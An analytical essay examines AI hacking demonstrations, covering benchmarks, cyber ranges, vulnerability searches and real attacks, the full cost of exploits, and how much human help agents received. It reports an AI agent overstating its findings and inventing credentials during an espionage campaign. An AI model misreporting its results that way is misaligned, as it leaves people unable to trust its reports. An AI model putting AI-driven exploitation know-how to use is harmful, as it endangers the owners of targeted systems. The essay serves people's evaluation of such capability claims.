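# Do AI Hacking Demonstrations Overstate Capability? Judging Reports That Leave Out Cost and Assistance

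## What AI hacking demonstrations are and what they are taken to prove

An AI hacking demonstration is a published result in which an AI system solves a security challenge, finds a flaw in software or writes code that exploits one. AI developers publish demonstrations when they release or withhold a model, security firms publish them to advertise their products, and government institutes and independent researchers publish them to track how quickly the technology is improving. The article, paper or post that presents the result is a demonstration report. Officials, companies and journalists use these reports to decide how worried to be. An accurate report can still mislead, because readers tend to infer from a success that the system worked alone, at low cost and against a realistic target, and the report may leave out that information.

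### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security, and an exploit is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) reports a modest vulnerability in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress, that could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. The exploit would be whatever the attacker builds to trick the browser.

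Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of vulnerabilities that the company had already reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It asked the model to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits. Later models do far better, but a reader should still check whether a report describes finding vulnerabilities or exploiting them.

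A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when it is found. A known vulnerability, or n-day, has already been disclosed or patched, though some users still run the flawed version. An attacker working on an n-day may have a public description or a patch to start from, which makes the job easier and the demonstration less impressive.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which the organisers hide a string of text, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it. The solver submits the flag, and scoring is quick and automatic, but a correct flag shows only that the solver obtained it. People often publish walkthroughs of particular challenges, and a model may have read them.

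Most demonstrations now involve an agent, a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results before it decides what to try next. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, instructions and feedback, is called the harness. Harnesses differ widely in how much of the work they do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly light harness that Anthropic used to test its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test whether suspected flaws were real. They also had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain a flaw, assigned separate agents to different files, and had a final agent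 check the bug reports.

*System Over Model* describes a very different arrangement, in which AISLE, a security firm that sells AI tools for finding flaws, fed every file of a codebase separately to a small, cheap model. The model never decided where to look. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan used no harness, only direct requests to OpenAI's o3 model. The headline "AI finds security flaw" would be true for all of these demonstrations, though the model did a different share of the work in each.

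Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. Other software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API, and providers charge for these requests by the token. The API cost of a demonstration is the resulting bill. It doesn't include wages or the time people spend checking whether the findings are real.

### Four kinds of demonstration

A benchmark score is the result of running a model on a fixed set of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average in spring 2026, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*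 gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. A benchmark has a great advantage over the other kinds of demonstration because the reader knows how many tasks the model failed, but its weakness is that someone built each task to have a solution.

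The larger benchmarks are cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its designers had not planted a route for the models to find, which answers part of the usual objection to such tests.

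A single case report describes how one person and one model found or exploited one flaw. Heelan was already auditing ksmbd, a part of Linux that shares files over a network, and tried o3 on bugs from that audit as a quick test. The model led Heelan to a zero-day. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, spent six hours with two free models and found the WPIDE flaw in software that runs on more than 40,000 websites. A third party confirmed it within a day. Such reports can describe the human part in useful detail, but they give no success rate, because readers don't hear from people who made similar attempts and found nothing.

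In a search of real software, a developer or security firm runs agents on existing code and counts the vulnerabilities they find. Fortune (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had identified over 500 zero-days in open-source libraries. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them at an API cost of $1.2 million. Such searches help defenders, whatever they prove about AI, because the flaws are real. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so the count can't be turned into a percentage score.

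The last kind is an account of a real attack. In *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, Arghire (2026) reported that Google's threat researchers had observed state-backed and criminal groups using multi-agent frameworks to speed up intrusions. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen something similar and had named a framework called Artex as the one attracting most attention. Artex was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The targets in these accounts are real, but investigators can mostly reconstruct what happened on the victim's systems. They seldom see the attacker's bills, the failed attempts elsewhere, or how often a person stepped in.

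### Five claims in one headline

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, covered OpenAI's search under a headline that a hurried reader could take to mean that AI can now seize any Linux computer. ("Root" is full administrative control.) In fact the flaws were all local, which means that an attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the machine. A headline like this can suggest five separate things:

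- The model can do the task at all.
- It can do the task without an expert.
- It can do the task cheaply.
- It worked the solution out itself.
- The result carries over to real systems that someone is defending.

One confirmed success shows that a model can do a task at all, however many attempts came before it. The remaining claims need their own evidence.

Hacking without an expert and hacking without any human help are easy to confuse, and a report may support only one of these claims. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning, but these were still engineers at the company that built the model. Otto's case is better evidence that the model can work without an expert, since Otto could barely read the code. It is poor evidence that the model can work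 alone, because Otto spent the six hours following its instructions, installing software and searching files by hand. Heelan's case supports neither claim, because an experienced researcher chose the target and could recognise a good answer.

Price is easy to misread even when the testers disclose it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the fastest run for Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both sums are small, but only the fastest run's time and cost were widely repeated.

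Benchmarks that reuse old flaws make it hard to tell whether a model worked out the solution itself, because it may simply remember a known vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for turning to zero-days, which can't be in the training data because nobody has discovered them yet. Using zero-days rules out memory of the flaw, but not hints from the people who ran the test.

Finally, reach depends on the target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists how Zero Energy differed from a company's live network. No security team was watching and responding, and the range had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models an unintended foothold inside it. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public version. So the test is strong evidence of what the models can do unaided, but weaker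 evidence that a member of the public could use them to break into a defended company network.

Developers' own risk categories can also combine the claims. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, explained that OpenAI's highest cyber rating applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. That definition covers capability, independence and reach, but not price.

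An invented case shows how a demonstration can support one claim about an agent's ability but not others. Suppose a firm announces that its agent broke into a widely used invoicing program for $12. The exploit works, and anyone with a copy of the program can confirm it. But the agent had failed in 39 earlier runs at about the same price, so the API cost of all 40 was about $480. A security engineer with ten years' experience had told the agent which of the program's 3,000 files to read. A student had described the same flaw online the year before, and the agent could search the web. The firm attacked a copy on its own test machine, with the login page disabled and nobody monitoring for intruders.

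The announcement is true, and it shows that the agent can produce a working exploit. It doesn't establish whether the agent could have done so without the engineer, whether it found the flaw itself or read about it, or whether a customer's installation would have stopped the attack at the login page. The $12 figure also leaves out the engineer's wages and the cost of the failed runs.

### The meaning of "overstate"

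To overstate a result is to claim more than the disclosed evidence supports, even if the claim turns out to be true. The invented firm's agent might well have succeeded without the engineer, and a later test might prove it. The original announcement would still have been an overstatement if it called the attack autonomous, because readers had no grounds for believing that at the time. In a milder, real example, The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) notes that readers of Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) can verify the patches but not how much of each exploit the model built on its own.

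A report can leave out evidence in good faith. Carlini and colleagues withheld details of most of the flaws they found because the software's makers had not yet patched them, and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

Overstatement often comes after publication. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with five months of human work, but as Thesis9 points out, the five months went into building the range, and nobody had timed a human attacker on it. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes a larger overstatement. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman concluded that, if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system. Newport recommended discounting AI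 companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders could check them.

That is a reasonable starting point, but sceptics can overstate too. Newport cited a test by AISLE in which eight existing models, some of them cheap, found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and he took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was nothing special. A reader replied, quoting AISLE's own account, that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. The test showed that the models could recognise the flaw in code they were handed, but not that they could have found it in the full codebase.

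### What is still in dispute

By late 2026 there is no serious doubt that leading models find real flaws and write working exploits. The evidence includes OpenAI's 948 Linux vulnerabilities, the institute's Zero Energy results and the volume of repairs. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states the agency's view of the newest models in its title.

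Current disagreements are about autonomy, price, reliability and reach. Of these, reliability is the hardest to judge from a large total. Finding 948 flaws somewhere in the Linux kernel gives little idea of how likely an agent is to get into one particular system an attacker has picked in advance.

Evidence about reach from real attacks is changing quickly. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin's report of Horne's warning. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen, and that the agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect. It also warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth.

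## Adding up the full cost

The invented firm's $12 was the API cost of the one run that worked, which is the winning-run cost. The API cost of all 40 runs, failures included, is the campaign cost, and it came to about $480. Neither figure covers any human work or equipment. The full cost does:

full cost = API cost of all runs + (human hours × hourly wage) + setup and computing infrastructure + checking of results

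Human hours are the time people spend choosing the target, writing the prompts and steering the agent. Checking is mostly labour too, but it needs its own line because it grows with the number of flaws an agent reports, whether or not they are real. With some assumed hours and a wage of $100 an hour, the firm's bill might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | 40 runs at $12 | $480 |
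| Human help | 6 hours of the engineer's time | $600 |
| Setup and infrastructure | 10 hours preparing the harness and test machine, plus $50 of server rental | $1,050 |
| Checking | 3 hours confirming the exploit | $300 |
| Full cost | | $2,430 |

The total is about 200 times the announced price, and labour makes up almost four-fifths of it. The firm could fairly object that it will reuse the harness. If it runs 100 such campaigns, the setup adds only about $10 to each, and an attacker who downloads a ready-made harness may pay even less. So it helps to know which costs the firm paid once and which it would pay for each new target.

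### Expected cost per success

The same model with the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore proposed pricing a model by the average cost of getting one correct answer from it. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the other runs, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. This gives:

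expected cost per success = c / p

If each run costs $12 and one in 40 succeeds, the expected cost per success is $480. If half the runs succeeded, it would be $24. If the model couldn't do the task at all, the expected cost would be infinite.

The actual cost of a success can differ widely from the average. Someone who paid for 40 runs at those odds would still have a 36% chance of getting no successes. The firm also has only a rough estimate of p, even if it counted every failure, because it stopped at its first success. A first success on the fortieth run is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 9% (a 95% confidence interval), so the expected cost of a success could be anything from roughly $130 to $19,000.

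The same formula can include the cost of human checking. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, adds about 28 cents to the price of every attempt, for 20 seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, before calculating the cost per success. When a person has to check every run, failures use up labour as well as tokens. For many exploits, a program can do the first check, so a person only has to review the results that pass.

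Applying the formula to a whole set of tasks assumes that they are all equally hard. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) worked out what happens when difficulty varies. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. One run at each task completes half of them, an average of two runs per success. If the agent then retries each failed task once, nine in ten of those retries are on hard tasks, so completions rise only to 59% while the total number of runs rises by half. The average is now about 2.5 runs per success.

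Huang found the same pattern in the records of a coding agent that had attempted 500 software tasks several times each. The average cost per completed task was $0.70 with one attempt per task and $1.32 with up to four. The tasks that the agent completed only on a fourth attempt cost about $10 each. These were programming tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to hacking. An attacker who will settle for any victim can go by the average cost, but one who needs to get into a particular system may have to pay much more.

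### The OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches

The gap between the cost of the winning run and the cost of the whole campaign is widest in searches for new flaws, where most runs find nothing important. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic had done about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000, roughly 400 times as much. Carlini and colleagues published both figures and warned that the smaller one "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

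Both figures are upper limits, so the ratio is approximate. The average run cost at most about $20, so the winning run may have been longer than usual. A reader who knew only the $50 figure and multiplied it by the number of runs would have overestimated the total cost at $50,000.

Charging the whole $20,000 to one flaw would also be unfair, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, an equal split would make them $500 each. But an equal split gives a minor bug the same value as the remote crash, the most critical flaw the search found in OpenBSD. The right share depends on what the buyer wanted. For a maintainer who would be glad to fix any of the flaws, each one cost around $500. Someone who needed a flaw as serious as the worst one had to pay for the whole search, and can't assume that another $20,000 would find a second.

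The other search for which Anthropic gave a cost covered FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw along with several other important ones. This time, Carlini and colleagues didn't give the cost of the successful run alone. They thought the old flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so the $10,000 is the cost of finding bugs and a poor guide to the cost of an attack. Checking was unusually cheap because an automatic tool detects this kind of memory error, and the team had not yet seen it raise a false alarm. Anthropic also paid security contractors to validate bug reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers, but it didn't publish their fees.

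Some of the most useful costs go unreported because the work failed. Carlini and colleagues say that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found, but they don't say what the scans cost. At the OpenBSD average of $20 per scan, three thousand would have cost $60,000. The model did find real flaws and write several working local exploits. But anyone estimating the price of a remote Linux exploit in April 2026 would need to know that this attempt produced none and, if that guess is right, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

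### The price of an exploit

Failed runs add much less to the full cost when most attempts succeed. Carlini and colleagues report the cost of two exploits for known Linux vulnerabilities that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws, and the model picked the 40 it judged promising and tried to exploit each one. More than half of these attempts succeeded, and the team chose two to describe.

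The prices cover only the two successful exploits. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, dividing by the success rate p accounts for them, and because p is above one half, this at most doubles the prices. For OpenBSD, the same correction is a factor of 400. Labour may add more than the failures do. The team spent several days verifying the two exploits and writing them up for publication, and three working days at $100 an hour would come to $2,400, close to the API cost of both. An attacker could skip most of that work, because running the exploit is enough to show that it works.

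Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported a price that needs less correction. The researchers let Mythos Preview try three times to exploit each of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows. It produced eight exploits that took full control of the machine, for $15,700 in API costs. The paper reported an average of about $2,000 per success, calculated by dividing the total by eight.

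The same experiment shows how much the cost depends on the result. Crashing Windows through 18 of the flaws cost $2,200, or about $120 each, a sixteenth of the cost of taking control. A report that gives only the cost of a crash therefore leaves out the cost of a break-in. Even the $2,000 for taking control covers only the exploit. As Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out, an attacker also needs time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

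Independent researchers can disclose both figures too. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. On the hardest task, the successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan noted that four agents were working in parallel, so the true cost was closer to $150. He urged AI developers to report how many tokens they spend attacking hard, real targets and how many exploits they get, even if they get none. From those two counts, a reader could at least calculate an average.

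### Simulated profits from smart contracts

Most software flaws have no obvious cash value, which makes it hard to say whether finding them is worth the money. Smart contracts are an exception. They are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers, so a flaw in one is worth whatever a thief could withdraw. Xiao, Killian and colleagues compared this value with the cost of finding the flaws, in a project for two research training programmes, MATS and Anthropic Fellows.

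Researchers began with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain over six months. They kept the 2,849 that met several conditions, including recent trading, public source code and at least $1,000 in funds available for trading. None had a vulnerability they knew of. In October 2025 they had GPT-5 attack each contract once on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The runs cost $1.22 on average and $3,476 in total. The agent found two new flaws, and its exploits took $3,694 in simulated funds.

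The cost per vulnerable contract was therefore $1,738, the average revenue was $1,847, and the margin was $109 per exploit. Nearly all the spending went on contracts where the agent found nothing. At the average cost per run, the two successful runs cost $2.44 in total, so a report that left out the failures could have listed $3,694 in revenue against $2.44 in costs.

The total margin of $218 doesn't include the time the researchers spent building the harness, choosing the filters and checking the exploits. A little over two hours of work at $100 an hour would have cancelled it. The margin also leaves out the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which attacked the same contracts. The researchers based their costs on GPT-5 because it was cheaper. The margin came from only two finds, and the campaign would have lost money if the agent had missed either.

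The researchers tested the exploits only on a simulated blockchain, so the takings were not income either. Each agent started with a million units of the simulated blockchain's currency, whereas a real thief would have to own or borrow any capital the exploit needed. A real thief would also face competition. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, an attacker who had discovered it independently drained about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer reached the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. The takings also depend on timing. The second flaw was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it, but it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract had more money behind it. A thief would then have to launder the proceeds and risk prosecution.

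Xiao, Killian and colleagues concluded that profitable autonomous exploitation was technically feasible. They regarded their costs as a rough upper estimate, since an attacker could screen out more of the hopeless contracts before paying for any runs. That is reasonable for the API bill. But the experiment shows that takings and API costs were roughly equal in autumn 2025, which is weaker evidence of profitability than a working criminal business would be.

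The study's larger headline figure, $4.6 million, is even less useful for judging profit. It comes from contracts that real attackers had already robbed, so the agents spent nothing on searching sound ones. The authors said they couldn't calculate a profit because they had selected contracts that were vulnerable. Two contracts also accounted for 92% of the value. *BountyBench* (2025) compares agents' costs with the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. It counts the cost of each agent's attempts at all 40 tasks and credits only the successes. This is the right way to treat failures, though every task also contained a flaw.

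### Hourly rates, harnesses and checking

Some reports price an agent by the hour. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, gives a figure of $59 an hour for one of its agents. An hourly rate can be compared with a salary, but the cost per result also depends on how many hours the agent takes. A slow agent with a low hourly rate may cost more per result than a faster agent with a higher one.

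In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in several harnesses on the same ten tasks, each of which required the agent to find a flaw in real software and trigger it. Their costs include failures. With a harness called OpenCode, the model solved all ten tasks for $8.58 in just under two hours of running time. With another, Cybench, it solved five for $49.34 in about 13.5 hours. Cybench cost less per hour ($3.66 against $4.42) but more than 11 times as much per solved task ($9.87 against $0.86).

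Lu and Chen ran each combination only once, so the exact ratio may not hold up. The ratio also depends on how success is defined. They counted any crash as a success, but they also reported how often the agent's input crashed the flawed version of the program and not the repaired one. OpenCode met that stricter standard on eight tasks and Cybench on three, which raises the price per success to $1.07 for OpenCode and $16.45 for Cybench. A dollar figure therefore applies only to a specific model, harness and definition of success.

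Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result either. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at exploiting flaws for $0.37 a case, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% for $14.92. A high API bill may therefore reflect a poor choice of model, and an attacker who chose better might pay much less.

A tool that saves money on model runs can also create more work for the people who read its results. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study of the Snyk VulnBench 2.0 benchmark, gives the number of findings each tool reported per known vulnerability it identified. Versions of Claude Code reported 1.21 to 1.34, and versions of Codex Security reported 4.80 to 7.85. Snyk sells a competing scanner, which reported 4.78. If checking a finding takes half an hour and labour costs $100 an hour, the checking costs about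 $60 per known vulnerability at the low end and $390 at the high end. Someone has to check the extra findings even though some may be real flaws missing from the benchmark's list.

### Why a price needs a date

API costs fall so quickly that a price without a date is of little use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

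Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If hacking follows the same pattern, the prices of the most impressive demonstrations will go out of date soonest.

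Applying that estimate to hacking is still an assumption, because the five benchmarks behind it cover mathematics, science and games (described in full in Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Rates also differ a great deal between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues' finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. The smart-contract study measures hacking more directly. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same number of tokens produced about 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier.

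These declines may apply only to the first item in the full-cost formula. Suppose the OpenBSD search had needed $10,000 of human work on top of its $20,000 API bill. At Epoch AI's rate, the same runs would cost about $1,500 a year later. If the human work stayed the same, the full cost would fall by less than two-thirds, from $30,000 to $11,500. As models get cheaper, the labour that reports tend to leave out becomes a larger part of the total, unless the models take over that work too.

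Leaving out failed attempts and labour makes an attack look cheaper than it was, but quoting last year's API bill makes it look more expensive than it is now.

### Comparison with expert labour

Someone who thinks the headlines about cheap exploits are basically right could reply that including the missing costs doesn't change the conclusion. An exploit that cost $4,000 instead of the reported $1,000 may still be a bargain if a specialist would have charged $20,000. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, well above the API cost of either Linux exploit for which a price was given.

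For writing exploits, the reply is probably correct. But the experts only estimated how long the work would take, and nobody timed them doing it. Published comparisons often have a similar weakness. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes an AI system that made 31 confirmed findings on a practice network for $112.40. The paper estimates that a junior tester charging $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours for the same coverage, which would cost $1,200 to $2,400, or roughly 10 to 21 times as much.

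That comparison bases the human tester's cost entirely on labour but includes no labour in the tool's cost. If someone spent four hours at the same rate setting up the tool and checking its findings, its cost would rise to about $710, and the human tester would be only 1.7 to 3.4 times as expensive. The authors call their comparison illustrative. They also note that human testers provide judgement and advice on repairs, and that the practice network was vulnerable by design, which makes the tool look better.

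Cost comparisons can also be biased against the AI agent. Erol and colleagues include a human baseline in their framework and assume that a qualified expert almost always gets the right answer, so the expert's cost is just the wage for the time spent. This is reasonable for exam questions but not for finding unknown flaws, because a skilled person can search for weeks and find nothing. A comparison that counts the cost of the agent's failed runs should also count the expert's wages for those weeks.

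A convincing test would give experts and agents the same targets, starting information and standard of success. The testers would log every hour and token used on both sides, including time spent supervising the agents and checking their output, and divide each side's full cost by its number of confirmed results. They should also test experts who use AI, since many professionals would work that way. Some of the targets would have to have no known flaws. Human experts could be very expensive on those targets, since people had been able to inspect OpenBSD's code for 27 years without reporting the flaw that Anthropic's $20,000 search found.

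## Recording what people contributed

Readers need to know what people did in a demonstration as well as how long they spent. An hour of an engineer's time adds the same amount to the full cost whether the engineer restarts a frozen program or tells the agent which file contains the flaw. But naming the file weakens a claim of autonomy much more, because the engineer has then done part of the hacking.

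### Six kinds of human help

People can help an agent by choosing the target, building the harness, steering, supplying ideas, stopping bad runs and checking results.

An AI can still work autonomously when a person chooses its target, if the choice is broad. A company that hires a penetration tester, a specialist who attacks a client's systems with permission, also names the systems to attack, and the tester can still work alone. If the choice is narrow, the person may have done much of the searching, as when the invented firm's engineer reduced 3,000 files to one. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten lab challenges that imitate flaws in company networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did very well when the testers directed them to a specific task, and did worse with less direction.

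People build the harness before the run starts, so it doesn't count as intervention, but it can greatly change the result. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public ranking of agents on security tasks, scores Claude Sonnet 5 at 42% in one harness and 59.3% in another. An agent can use a general harness on new targets without further help from its builders, but a harness built around one target may contain part of the solution.

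Steering means telling the agent what to do next while it works. Even the prompt "continue" counts, because the agent had stopped and a person thought the job was unfinished. An agent that needs such prompts can't work unattended, though it may still be solving the technical problems itself. Supplying an idea weakens the claim about the agent's ability more, because the person contributes part of the solution. One good hint can matter more than fifty prompts to continue, so the number of prompts means little without their content.

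A person who stops a frozen run is doing a job that a timer could do, but stopping a run because the agent has chosen a hopeless approach takes expertise. Without that intervention, the agent might have spent the rest of its budget on the same approach.

Checking comes after the agent has finished, so it doesn't change who found the flaw. But an agent that can't tell its real findings from its false ones still needs a person to separate them. A checker who sends a wrong answer back for another attempt is also steering the agent.

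### Automation and autonomy

Companies sometimes call a product autonomous because it runs without a human operator. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argued in *Cybersecurity AI* that this confuses autonomy with automation. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, while an autonomous system adapts to situations its designers did not program it for. By this definition, a scanner that checks websites against a list of known problems is only automated, even if it runs all night without help. An agent that needs a person to approve its plans is closer to autonomy if it changes those plans in response to what it finds.

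Mayoral-Vilches proposed six levels, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything by hand |
| 1 | Manual tools | A person makes every decision and tools carry out commands |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | A model helps to plan and a person carries out the plan |
| 3 | Semi-automated | The system plans, scans and exploits in well-defined cases, and a person handles the rest |
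| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | The system also proposes repairs, with a person overseeing it |
| 5 | Autonomous | The system does everything in all conditions without a person |

In a 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches placed the most advanced systems at Levels 3 to 4 and regarded Level 5 as an aspiration. The paper's main example of exaggeration is XBOW, an AI penetration tester that had reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws. XBOW's makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input. They also acknowledged that their security team had reviewed its roughly 1,060 findings before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

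Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the comparison as an employee of Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. CAI competes with XBOW and is the paper's only example of a Level 4 system. The paper also applies its rules unevenly. It rates any system that requires human approval no higher than Level 3, yet it describes CAI as having a human supervisor who oversees its choices.

The distinction between automation and autonomy doesn't depend on that interest, and the criticism of XBOW's advertising is fair. But the review before submission shows only that people vouched for the findings, not that XBOW needed help to make them. The number of findings the reviewers rejected would have been more informative. The levels are also awkward for judging a single demonstration, because an agent that breaks into a network without help but never proposes a repair has no obvious place on the scale. Describing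 each human role would avoid this problem.

### The espionage campaign

The best-known dispute about autonomy concerns a real attack, which Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

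People chose the targets and built the software that connected Claude to existing hacking tools. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated in its announcement that people were involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, as quoted in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

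Anthropic said it based its percentage on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It gave no formula and didn't define a unit of work, and the choice of unit makes a large difference. In one of its two detailed examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share is about 3 to 5%, assuming the operator's shorter times go with Claude's shorter times and the longer with the longer. Anthropic also listed 14 individual actions by Claude and 2 by the operator in the first example, and 9 and 2 in the second. Measured by actions, the human share is 13% in the first and 18% in the second. If the unit is a final decision to go ahead, the human share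 is 100%.

"Tactical work" may also exclude the time the attackers spent planning the campaign and building their software, and Anthropic could see only how they used Claude. A count based on activity includes failed work too. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to validate its claims carefully. Each false claim would have added to the AI's share of the activity while creating more work for people.

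Outside experts disagreed about what the account proved. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same attackers. CyberScoop reported that he also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the attack as a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, in which people supervised the critical decisions.

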